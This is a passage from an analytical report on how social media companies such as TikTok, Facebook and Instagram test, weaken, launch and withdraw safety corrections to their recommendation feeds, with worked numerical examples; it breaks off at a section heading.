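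New York's attorney general has since added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. In response, the company confirmed that some users may keep the original version during a test but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

### When a holdout from a safety feature is defensible

There is a serious argument for testing safeguards this way. An operator that gives a new protection to everyone at once may never find out whether it works. Dispersion could fail, or it could push away helpful videos, such as survivors' accounts. People in a holdout keep the feed everyone had the week before, so the test does not expose them to a new danger.

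That last point weakens as evidence comes in. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a promising treatment. They normally ask for consent, have someone monitor the results as they arrive, and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. The people in TikTok's holdout did not know they were in one. The review put the usual length of such tests at six months to a year.

The purpose of the test also matters, because checking whether the safeguard works and measuring its effect on daily active users (DAU) may need groups of very different sizes. TikTok's reviewers called the decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU". The company's explanation that it was checking whether the safeguard worked could still be true, since one experiment can measure both.

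Suppose that 1% of users fall into a harmful run of videos without the safeguard and 0.5% do with it. In a holdout of 15,000 people, the measured rate would usually be within about 0.16 percentage points of the true 1%, which is precise enough to show the benefit. TikTok's holdout was a thousand times larger. An operator needs a group that size to detect a change such as a fall of 0.05 percentage points in the share of users who open the app each day. Rare harms also require larger groups, since a harm that affects one person in 10,000 would appear only once or twice among 15,000. But nothing made public so far suggests that TikTok chose the size of its holdout to detect rare harms.

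A former team leader in TikTok's trust and safety department told Businessweek that the holdout was much too large and should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. The reviewers recommended reducing it to less than 1% of users and limiting each person's time in it to seven days. According to an update to their document, a group one-tenth the size would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the protection.

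If the operator excludes minors, it learns nothing about how the safeguard works for them. A staggered launch avoids most of this problem. The operator gives the safeguard to a random half of teenagers in the first week, compares the two halves, and gives it to the rest in the second week. This provides less precise evidence about long-run effects, but nobody goes without the safeguard for a year.

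US senators have asked TikTok how many minors it put in the experiment, whether it assessed the risk beforehand, and what the results were. In their letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), they also ask whether TikTok still withholds safety features from minors to measure the effect on engagement or revenue. Depending on the answers, the experiment may look like a badly designed safety test or like an attempt to find out how much the safety features would hurt the business.

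### The 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for teenagers. When the hour is up, they have to enter a passcode to keep watching. They can also raise the limit to two hours or turn it off.

According to Allyn and colleagues, TikTok found in an experiment that the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A few teenagers may have cut back much more, but the prompt did little for most of them.

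The result fits the conditions under which TikTok approved the tool. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports from the Kentucky lawsuit that an executive agreed to the tool only if its effect on the company's "core metrics" was minimal, and that staff planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. The measures of success included public trust gained through media coverage, but not a reduction in teenagers' screen time.

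A binding limit could not have met those conditions. If no teenager could watch for more than 60 minutes a day, the average would have fallen from 108.5 minutes to 60 or less, a drop of at least 45%. Internal documents quoted in the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) set an even stricter condition for several safety features, that the time minors spent on the app fall by no more than 5%. For teenagers averaging 108.5 minutes, that is about five and a half minutes a day.

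TikTok's other tools for managing screen time met the same standard. Staff expected little effect from a dashboard that showed people how long they had spent on the app, because it raised awareness without intervening. An executive said the videos that encourage users to take a break were a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

The states suing TikTok chose these quotations. A company spokesman said the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also pointed out that TikTok had introduced its screen-time limits voluntarily. But he did not dispute the 1.5-minute figure in his published reply, and more context is unlikely to show that limits producing a 1.4% reduction were effective.

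### What the classifier misses

Filters, demotions and diversity rules all depend on software or people recognising the material. At TikTok, software checks videos first, and human moderators see a video only once it has a certain number of views. Some self-harm videos passed these checks and got more than 75,000 views before TikTok removed them.

TikTok calls the share of rule-breaking material it fails to remove "leakage". Its leakage rates ranged from about 30% to 100% across six categories of content involving the abuse or sexualisation of minors. One of these rates, 39.13%, matches 9 misses out of 23, so the samples may have been small, but even a small sample can show that a filter has large gaps. An internal message quoted by ABC News gives a reason to distrust the more flattering numbers companies publish: "these metrics do not account for the content that we miss".

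A filter may also cover less than its name suggests. TikTok offers parents a Restricted Mode meant to keep out mature content. Nearly two years after TikTok began promoting it, the company's head of minor safety wrote that it fell short of users' expectations for almost every theme, including violence and profanity. It works only in the main feed, so a teenager can still watch the same videos by searching or by following the people who post them. According to the State of Hawai‘i, TikTok's version in another country removed posts that the American version let through, so at least part of the gap was TikTok's choice.

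### How the objective works against the limit

After a classifier filters the candidates, the ranking system chooses the items with the highest predicted engagement, and these may be the ones the classifier should have removed. The classifier's mistakes therefore matter more than they would if the system chose at random from what was left. Suppose a feed shows ten of 1,000 candidate videos to a teenager who has been watching diet videos. A hundred of the candidates promote extreme dieting, and the ranking model scores all of them above the rest.

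| Share of the 100 diet videos that the filter catches | Diet videos left | Diet videos among the ten shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

The operator could truthfully report that it had filtered out 90% of extreme diet videos, even though this teenager still saw nothing but extreme diet videos. Real feeds are rarely so lopsided, but real services have millions of videos, so even a filter that catches 99% of the extreme diet videos may leave enough to fill one person's feed for weeks.

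Creators add to the pressure. In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that, wherever Facebook drew the line for acceptable content, posts got more engagement as they approached it. He proposed demoting posts more steeply the closer they came, so that provocative ones would lose reach. The demotion has to outweigh the extra engagement, and staff have to retrain the classifier whenever creators find a style it doesn't recognise. TikTok had a similar problem with its live streams. After an internal investigation, an official concluded that the most engaging content "may not be the content we want".

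The system's record of each user can also undo a limit. In March 2023 TikTok began letting people refresh their main feed, and told them it would be as if they had just signed up. According to the State of Hawai‘i, the effect lasts for 200 videos, after which the system again uses everything the person watched before the refresh. At eight seconds a video, that takes less than half an hour. To make the refresh last, TikTok would have to permanently discard the old viewing history, which is its best evidence of what keeps that person watching.

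## Testing a correction and deciding whether to launch it

A team that wants to correct a feed may propose a new weight, a prediction trained on survey answers or a stronger demotion. The proposal usually has to pass the same kind of A/B test as a new button or advertising format. After a week or two, the team takes the results to a meeting, where managers weigh the drop in app use against the gain in users' welfare, although the test measures use far more precisely than welfare.

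### What the test can measure

Suppose an operator with $100 billion in yearly revenue tests a change that cuts views of harmful posts by 20% and sessions by 0.2%. If revenue is proportional to sessions, launching the change costs $200 million a year.

A large test can detect that loss. Suppose users average 70 sessions in two weeks, with a standard deviation of 70. With ten million users in each group, the standard error of the difference is 70 × √(2 ÷ 10,000,000), or about 0.03 sessions, which is 0.045% of the average. The dashboard would show a fall of 0.2%, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points (two standard errors).

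The benefit is harder to measure. If the operator has a classifier that counts harmful posts, the dashboard will also show the 20% cut in views, but not whether the cut helped users. To learn that, the operator has to survey them. If one user in a thousand answers a question about well-being, each group supplies 10,000 answers, and the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations. Ending the runs of self-harm videos in the earlier example would raise the average by 0.005 standard deviations, which is too small to detect with this many answers.

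So the managers see a precise loss in dollars, but nobody has priced the benefit. They could at least calculate the cost of preventing each harmful view. If two billion users each see one harmful post a day, a 20% cut prevents 146 billion views a year. At a cost of $200 million, that is about $1.40 per thousand views. Executives could then weigh that cost against the harm, though they might still reject the correction.

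Even tiny losses are worth worrying about because they add up. Fifty changes that each reduce sessions by 0.1% would leave 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, of the original number, a loss of $4.9 billion a year in this example. The real total would probably be smaller, because several corrections may demote the same posts and the operator loses the same session only once. Fifty ordinary improvements of 0.1% each would also add about 5%. An operator could set aside some of that growth, for instance by allowing safety changes to reduce sessions by up to 1% a year in total, and choose the changes that prevent the most harm per lost session. In the decisions that have become public, Facebook seems to have judged each proposal on its own.

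### Who has to agree

In 2017, current and former Facebook employees told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that any suggestion to adjust the feed had to come with a deep analysis of its effect on engagement. Around that time the company added another review for what it called integrity changes, which were meant to reduce misinformation, spam or hostility. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes this review, which staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Every significant integrity proposal needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. If they could not agree, Zuckerberg decided.

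Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the process, said that engineers who were used to autonomy had perhaps gone too far after the 2016 election. She thought it reasonable to worry that their politics might influence the platform. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, said he wanted to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the work. That is a fair aim for changes that affect what billions of people read, but a change made to increase engagement can alter political speech just as much, as MSI did when parties began posting more attacks.

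The review stopped a classifier for extremely polarised content and a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. It allowed penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news or sent users to pages crowded with advertisements. The Common Ground team, which Facebook had set up to reduce polarisation, warned in a mid-2018 document that some of its own ideas were "antigrowth" and would require the company to take a moral stance. That September, managers told the feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value".

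### Posts that are "bad for the world"

The best-documented case of a company weakening a correction because of a metric dates from 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. It then trained a model to predict users' answers and demoted the posts the model flagged.

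The demotion reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and that this had prompted the team to try something else. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved that version.

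The following invented example shows how a weaker demotion can protect engagement. Posts are scored by predicted engagement, and three bad posts each compete for a place with a harmless post that scores 5.

| Bad post | Original score | Strong demotion (× 0.4) | Weak demotion (× 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral rumour | 12 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Political insult | 8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Recycled clickbait | 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.95 |

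The strong demotion replaces all three posts and gives up 7 + 3 + 0.5 = 10.5 points of predicted engagement. The weak one replaces only the clickbait and gives up 0.5 points, so it removes a third of the bad posts for about a twentieth of the lost engagement. Applying it to more posts would remove more bad ones with similarly small losses. But the rumour and the insult, which the user is most likely to engage with, stay where they were.

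Roose and colleagues give no figures for either experiment, so readers cannot tell how much benefit Facebook gave up or how many sessions it saved, though the approved version was still better than doing nothing. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, replied that the effect on time spent is never the only reason for a change to the feed, and that the people who had spoken to the reporters had no power to make decisions. However, the reporters had seen the written summary, in which the reason given for trying again was the fall in sessions.

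### Three proposals that reached Zuckerberg

In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals. One was to remove downstream MSI, the bonus for posts likely to be reshared, from the ranking of all posts, not just civic and health ones. Facebook was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In her memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

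The team could have shown a large fall in misinformation and still had its proposal rejected, because the condition limited the acceptable loss but named no benefit that would justify a larger one. The word "material" also left the limit vague. An engineer who doesn't know whether a 0.1% or a 1% loss is too much has good reason to propose a mild change.

Facebook staff also brought Zuckerberg a proposal that month to explore demoting pages that relied on "manufactured virality", their term for building large audiences by copying posts that had already gone viral elsewhere. According to Time's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*, these pages accounted for 19% of all views of page content but 64% of views of misinformation from pages. A view of one of their posts was therefore about 7.6 times as likely to be of misinformation as a view of another page's post. The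 team expected no loss of sessions or likes from demoting the pages.

After the meeting, the team put the idea aside "in favor of projects that have a clearer integrity impact". Some researchers thought the change might reduce MSI, but the account of the meeting does not show that this was the deciding factor. Facebook said that its researchers did pursue the idea, found no significant impact at first and were free to continue. A small loss of engagement did not guarantee approval, but Zuckerberg did approve other suggestions from the safety staff at the same meeting, including demotions based on each user's own feedback.

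Politics played a larger part in an earlier decision. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before joining Facebook, proposed a change called "Sparing Sharing" to reduce the spread of posts that the most active users favoured disproportionately. A user who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts influences the feed far more than one who does so with 15, and Facebook had found that its most active users were much more partisan than average. Some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

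Kaplan and other executives objected. People who heard Kaplan said he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. He told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg listened to both sides in a short meeting. According to people briefed on it, he told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%, and asked them not to bring him anything like that again.

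Cutting a correction by 80% can leave very little of its effect. Suppose the original proposal counted each action by a hyperactive user at a tenth of its normal value, a 90% discount. Cutting that discount by 80% leaves a discount of 18%, so 1,500 actions would count as 1,230 instead of 150. The hyperactive user would still have 82 times the influence of a user with 15 actions, compared with 100 times before the change and ten times under the original proposal.

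The recorded objections to Sparing Sharing were about fairness to publishers and its effect on conservatives, not its effect on sessions. Uribe left Facebook within the year, frustrated by what he saw as executives' narrow focus on American politics. He agreed that proposals like his affected conservatives more in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries.

### Hiding like counts

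Project Daisy left the ranking formula alone. It hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author, to make teenagers less anxious about how their posts were doing. Internal documents also describe it as a way to show that the company "cares about wellbeing". The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper based on the documents that Haugen disclosed, reports the commercial results of the tests:

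| Measure | Instagram | Facebook (Australia only) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.23% (± 2.29) |
| Advertisements shown in the feed | −0.06% (± 0.19) | −0.29% (± 0.27) |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.92% (± 0.30) | −0.43% (± 0.31) |

On Instagram, the loss of revenue could have been from 0.1% to 1.9%. People saw about the same number of advertisements but clicked on fewer, so a drop in the number shown probably didn't cause the loss. Engagement also fell, both among teenagers and overall. On Facebook, the test was too small to measure the effect on revenue precisely, and revenue could have fallen by as much as 2.5% or risen by as much as 2.1%.

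Users who tried Daisy on Instagram cared less about likes and said it was good for them and for others. One was pleased that nobody else would know if a post had flopped. But users also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and some wanted to know that before deciding whether to read a meme or watch a video. On Facebook, teenagers reported benefits similar to those on Instagram, while older users had not worried much about likes before.

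The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, but called the case for it "a judgment call". It cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. It recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook, where teenagers made up only about 5% of users and likes were not a leading concern. A later document set out two options for Instagram: launch Daisy after more research and adjustments, or block the launch because Daisy had missed its commercial targets, including one for revenue.

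Instagram launched Daisy in May 2021, 14 months after the proposed date, as a setting that users had to turn on. The company said hiding likes was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", which matches its research. Giving users a choice is sensible when reactions are so mixed, but the company could also have hidden likes by default for teenagers and let them turn the counts back on.

The default matters because few people change their settings. Cunningham and colleagues report that controls over ranking often go unused, although the choices of people who use them agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Mosseri testified in August 2026 that a feature Instagram introduced in 2021 to help teenagers regulate their time had lower uptake than he had hoped (Michigan Public, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). If hiding like counts for everyone would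 cost 1% of revenue, an optional setting that one user in 20 turns on would cost roughly 0.05%, but most of the anxious teenagers would still see the counts.

### Getting friends to post more

For years, Facebook's users have complained that they see too few posts from friends. *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) cites a Meta document that ranks this complaint second only to seeing too many advertisements. The US agency had sued Meta, alleging that it maintained a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Meta had let sharing with friends get worse because users had nowhere else to go.

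At the trial in May 2025, an FTC lawyer questioned Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, about an experiment in a 2021 presentation. Feiner describes the exchange in *Getting people to share more with their friends isn’t always worthwhile*. The experiment led people to share more original posts but spend less time on Facebook and open it less often. The lawyer suggested this would be bad for Facebook because it can't show as many ads to people who see all their friends' posts and leave. Alison pointed out that MSI had also fallen, so users might have missed posts they cared about even more, such as those from a support group.

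Both explanations fit the figures. Time and sessions would fall whether users caught up with friends in ten minutes and left satisfied or left because the feed had become dull. Facebook could have distinguished the two by asking users in the experiment whether they had seen what they came for. Either way, the result casts doubt on MSI, because the score was introduced to bring friends together and it fell when people shared more with their friends.

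Other tests gave different results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes one in which Facebook raised the amount of friends' posts in some feeds by 20% and cut it by 20% in others. Time spent barely changed either way. But the FTC cites an internal finding that time spent on Instagram rose in experiments that boosted posts from friends and family. The effect probably depends on which posts the system adds and what they replace.

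The court ruled for Meta. It found that people see fewer posts from friends mainly because their friends post less, and that users' behaviour contradicts their survey answers. The strongest evidence came from comparing users who had Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos mostly from strangers, with a group that did not. Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. This is good evidence that Reels keeps people on the app, but weaker evidence that they prefer it on reflection, because people can spend time on an app and later regret it.

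### The incentive argument

These cases suggest a general reason why corrections are hard to launch. If some harm comes from the same posts and features that raise engagement, the corrections that remove the most harm will often reduce engagement the most. If revenue also depends on engagement and companies judge launches by it, they will tend to weaken or reject those corrections, even when nobody involved wants the harm.

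Over the long run, revenue follows engagement. Hagey and Horwitz note that nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in 2020 revenue came from selling users' attention to advertisers. Witnesses at the FTC trial testified that advertising money depends on time spent. A document prepared for Meta's board forecast that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

For a single change, use and revenue are less closely connected. The shift to Reels greatly increased the time people spent, but it cost Meta revenue in the short term because Meta shows fewer advertisements on Reels than elsewhere. Operators can also earn more from the same amount of use. According to the FTC, Meta more than tripled the share of advertisements in Facebook's feed between 2014 and January 2025. An operator that shows one advertisement for every ten posts could offset a 0.2% loss of sessions by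 adding one more for every 5,000 posts, if users tolerated it. However, it could have added that advertisement without making the correction, so the correction still costs it revenue.

Facebook (2018) provides evidence that a company can accept such a loss of engagement. In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that changes made in the previous quarter, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of the total, according to the BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online*, or around two minutes for each of the 1.4 billion daily users. Quarterly revenue was still 47% higher than a year earlier.

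The rise in revenue doesn't prove that the cut cost Facebook nothing. If revenue had been proportional to time spent and the cut had applied for the whole quarter, Facebook would have earned about $13.7 billion without the cut instead of $13.0 billion, and revenue would have grown by 55% instead of 47%. Few people outside the company would have noticed the difference. Still, the chief executive had announced a loss of time as large as that from fifty corrections that each reduced it by 0.1%. Facebook later hesitated over smaller losses, even though it could afford them.

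The same announcement shows when a company is likely to accept a loss. Zuckerberg said the change would make the business stronger over the long term, and staff feared that people who watched too much video would eventually leave. He was accepting less use in the short term to keep people on the platform longer. A correction that helps people outside the platform, or a small group of vulnerable users, offers the company no such benefit.

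**In several cases, harm has come from what raises engagement.** According to a 2016 internal presentation quoted by Horwitz and Seetharaman, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools. Some of these people might have found the groups anyway by searching, so the tools may not have caused all of those joins. The fall in sessions in the "bad for the world" experiment is more direct evidence, because it shows that at least some posts that users considered harmful had been bringing people back.

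Correcting a recommender does not always reduce engagement. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero reduced misinformation without reducing activity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by engagement together with measures of quality and survey answers can increase retention more than ranking by engagement alone. The conflict between the correction and the business objective is therefore strongest when people enjoy or can't resist the harmful posts, and weak when they are tired of clickbait.

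Companies judge launches by engagement, but not only by engagement. Policy staff weakened or stopped several proposals because of their effect on conservative publishers. Money sometimes counts directly. The FTC quotes an internal instruction at Meta to hold back any quality improvement that cost money until revenue was well above forecast. The FTC chose that line to support its case, and the instruction may have been temporary, but it suggests that launching a correction can depend on the company's current revenue as well as on the correction's merits.

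### When the loss reverses

Judging a change by engagement would do less damage if the tests lasted longer. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes a post by five of Meta's data scientists about a trial in which people were sent only a few, highly relevant notifications. These people were more satisfied but at first used Facebook less. The team suspected that satisfied users would eventually come back, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Their use gradually recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than people who received the usual number of notifications.

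A team looking only at the first two weeks would have rejected a change that was good for both users and the company. People probably learn to ignore an app that interrupts them too often, and need time to notice that it has stopped. A short test therefore measures the loss from the missing reminders but not the gain from new habits.

Better prediction can also reduce what the business loses from a correction. An ordinary system sends a notification when someone is likely to click on it, but that person might have opened the app anyway. Suppose a notification raises one user's chance of opening Instagram from 90% to 92% and another's from 20% to 35%. A system that predicts clicks favours the first user, although the notification raises the second user's chance by 15 percentage points and the first's by only 2. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram chose notifications by the difference they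 made, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

Not every loss reverses, though. When Facebook switched off most of its ranking for some users, their use was still falling when the test ended. The notification experiment is a reason to test a promising correction for longer before rejecting it, but it doesn't show that the loss will reverse.

### Pressure from advertisers

Facebook has rejected the premise that it profits from harm. In October 2021 it said that this premise "misunderstands where our own commercial interests lie", and that it had invested $13 billion and employed more than 40,000 people to keep users safe (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*). Users may leave a platform that upsets them, and advertisers may stop buying space on it.

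Advertisers can put pressure on a platform. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found major brands' advertisements next to inappropriate sexual videos on Reels, and argues that Instagram was putting future revenue at risk. But this pressure works best for content that would embarrass a brand if a screenshot showed its advertisement alongside, and does little for a teenager who loses sleep or watches hundreds of sad videos, each harmless by itself.

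Users' disapproval seems to have little effect on Meta's revenue. An internal study cited by the court found that users' opinion of Facebook had no significant and consistent effect on its advertising revenue or on how much they posted, commented or liked. The court also concluded that these opinions mostly reflect news coverage, so the study doesn't show that people will keep using a feed that makes them unhappy. But the study would make it hard for a safety team to argue at a launch meeting that a better reputation will pay for a correction.

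### Doubts about errors and benefits

Some proposals should be rejected. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful and a classifier catches 90% of them, but also flags 2% of harmless posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 90 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the posts it demotes are harmless. In that case, a weak demotion is a reasonable precaution.

People can also turn a correction against others. Facebook staff built a detector for "hate bait", posts that obey the rules on hate speech but attract many hateful comments. According to Roose and colleagues' sources, Facebook used it only in groups because the policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this, saying that the detector could punish publishers for what their followers wrote and that opponents could reduce a page's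 reach by filling its comments with abuse. The detector's reliance on comments from strangers is a real flaw, whatever the policy team's motives were.

The benefits may also be doubtful. Rosen said that a tool for telling people they had interacted with false news worked less well than the company had hoped. The 2020 election experiments changed what people saw without measurably changing their political attitudes, so an executive could reasonably question how much a further cut in divisive posts would achieve.

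These doubts are legitimate reasons to weaken a correction, but a company needs evidence other than a fall in sessions to support them. If the team worries that a classifier flags harmless posts, it should have people check a sample of the flagged posts. If it worries that the change won't help anyone, it should run the test for longer and survey the users most exposed to the harm. In the "bad for the world" experiment, the team called the first results good but weakened the demotion because sessions had fallen.

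## Keeping a correction in force, and why many were reversed

A correction may not last after it launches. Facebook has withdrawn some corrections on schedule, others because they worked badly, and others after its political position changed. A correction can also stop working without anyone deciding to end it, because of a software fault or because the recommender learns from people's reactions to it.

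| Cause | Case | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned expiry | Break-glass measures for the US election | October 2020 to early 2021 | Facebook withdrew many in December and restored some after 6 January |
| Bad results | Explore feed | October 2017 to March 2018 | Users were less satisfied, so Facebook ended the test |
| Change of politics and strategy | Demotion of political content | February 2021 to January 2025 | Meta ended it after Donald Trump's re-election |
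| Silent failure | Demotion of posts from repeat sharers of false news | October 2021 to March 2022 | A fault gave the posts extra reach |
| Relearning | Sleep reminders on a Chinese video service | April to May 2022 | People used the service more at night |

### Emergency measures with an end date

Facebook's 63 break-glass measures for the 2020 election ranged from small ranking changes to freezes on comments. One lowered a post's rank in proportion to a classifier's suspicion, so a post with a 5% estimated chance of inciting violence got a 5% demotion. Another gave more weight to "news ecosystem quality", Facebook's internal score for the quality of news publishers. Records that Facebook later gave to congressional investigators include these dates:

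| Measure | Launched | Withdrawn | Restored | Withdrawn again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote possible incitement to violence | 26 October | 3 December | After 6 January | 25 January |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted false news | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| Boost high-quality news and demote low-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |
| Slow the spread of links to unknown websites | 9 October | 10 December | – | – |
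| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | – | – |

The news boost raised traffic to CNN, NPR and The New York Times and lowered it for partisan sites on both sides, including Breitbart and Occupy Democrats. According to *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*, a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald, some employees asked at a company meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. They were told that Facebook had never intended to keep the break-glass measures. A spokesman said the company had made the change to limit false claims about the election.

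After Haugen's disclosures, Rosen (2021), who ran Facebook's integrity work, gave a fuller explanation in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He described the measures as meant for moments when a surge of activity might overwhelm the company's normal enforcement. Some measures automatically removed posts at a lower level of confidence than usual, before any reviewer had looked at them. Facebook gradually switched some measures off as warning signs, such as the number of posts users reported, returned to their earlier levels. It kept many others until the inauguration.

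This is a good reason to end automatic removals, which delete more innocent posts the longer they run. It applies less well to the news boost, which deleted nothing and relied on a score that Facebook already had. If that score was good enough to use during a disputed election, the company needed some other reason to give it less weight in an ordinary week. Facebook may have had one, such as the loss of reach for smaller publishers, but publicly it said only that the change was temporary.

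The warning signs are also hard to interpret. By early December, Facebook's indicators of incitement had returned to their pre-election level, and it chose 8 December as its target date for withdrawing the emergency measures. But those measures were still running when it took the readings, so a low reading could mean either that the danger had passed or that the measures were holding it down. Facebook could tell which only by switching the measures off for some users and not others.

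### What happened after the withdrawals

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, followed about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021, focusing on chains of at least 100 reshares. Daily views of misinformation in these chains fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the vote on 3 November. Views jumped the day after the election, fell in late November, and rose again in December as Facebook withdrew its measures. The number of large misinformation chains grew roughly tenfold in early to mid-December. These chains averaged 770 reshares before 9 October, 495 while most measures were in force, and 572 in the rest of December.

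The researchers think the withdrawals are the simplest explanation for the December rise, since interest in politics normally fades after an election, but they cannot prove it. Supporters of Donald Trump were spreading claims of a stolen election that month, so the supply of false posts may also have grown. Meta did not give the academics on the team the details they requested about its measures. Many measures were already running when the jump on 4 November came, so the measures could not contain every surge.

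Facebook reinstated some measures after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described an internal spreadsheet showing that as many as 22 of the measures Facebook used that day had been rolled back at some point after the election. A longer company list shows that at least 34 of the 63 measures ended after 8 December. Haugen overstated the speed when she said that Facebook had switched the measures off or restored the old settings as soon as the election was over. Most of the documented withdrawals came a month later, and a few measures never ended.

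Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one part of its election plan. No study has shown that keeping the measures would have prevented the attack, whose organisers also used other services. The timing of their removal is easier to fault. In early December Facebook considered a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep its protections until a runoff election in Georgia on 5 January. It decided that a state election did not qualify, because the measures were for national events that might overwhelm its usual processes. Yet Trump was still disputing the national result, and Facebook had planned for a contested result.

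Growth may have influenced the decision too. Bagchi and colleagues cite Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, in which some employees say that Facebook revoked the safeguards for the sake of growth. Twitter, which had made retweeting harder before the election, reversed that change in the same month. Sharing on Twitter had fallen 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation*. Both companies said they no longer needed the changes, and because the measures were labeled temporary, neither company had to decide publicly whether their benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

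A few election measures became permanent. In November Facebook began halving the score of any post that a classifier considered at least 50% likely to be hate speech. In December it raised the threshold to 70%, which wrongly demotes fewer posts but misses more hate speech. After 6 January it returned to 50%, and later that month it decided to keep a version permanently. In late 2019 Facebook had also begun keeping downstream MSI out of the ranking of political posts, and Rosen wrote in October 2021 that this change was still in place. It had no expiry date because Facebook had made it part of normal ranking.

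### The Explore feed

Some corrections should end. In autumn 2017 Facebook was testing a split feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. The main feed kept posts from friends and family, while nearly all posts from publishers and other public pages moved to a second feed called Explore, unless the page paid to promote them. Facebook ran the test because users had said they wanted to see more from their friends.

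Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the feed, said that people surveyed were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and that having two feeds had not helped them connect with friends and family (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*). He published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much satisfaction fell.

The test also seems to have made false news more prominent. Gizmodo's *Facebook Decides You Don’t Need Two News Feeds* cites a New York Times report that users and publishers in some of the countries saw fabricated and sensational stories gain influence. Filip Struharik, social media editor of the Slovak news site Denník N, explained that "people usually don't share boring news with boring facts." His site's engagement on Facebook fell by 30%.

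An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody shares more false stories. A user's feed contains 20 news stories from publishers, one of them false, and five shared by friends, one of them also false. Two of the 25 stories are false, or 8%. After the publishers' stories move to Explore, one of the remaining five is false, or 20%. The number of false stories has halved, but the number of accurate ones has fallen from 23 to four.

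The evidence about false news came from people with an interest in the outcome, because publishers had lost their audience. But Facebook's own surveys supported the same conclusion, and its stated reason for ending the test matched the test's aim, which was to improve contact between friends. Facebook measured whether contact had improved and stopped the test after about five months. An operator that could not withdraw a failed change would be harder to correct.

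Facebook also withdrew a news-ranking signal called transparent authorship on its merits in December 2021. The signal rewarded publishers that told readers who wrote and edited their articles. The company said in an update to *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, 2020) that the signal had not significantly affected the news ecosystem. It again published no data, but the decision seems reasonable, since a signal with no effect still has to be maintained.

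### Four years of less politics

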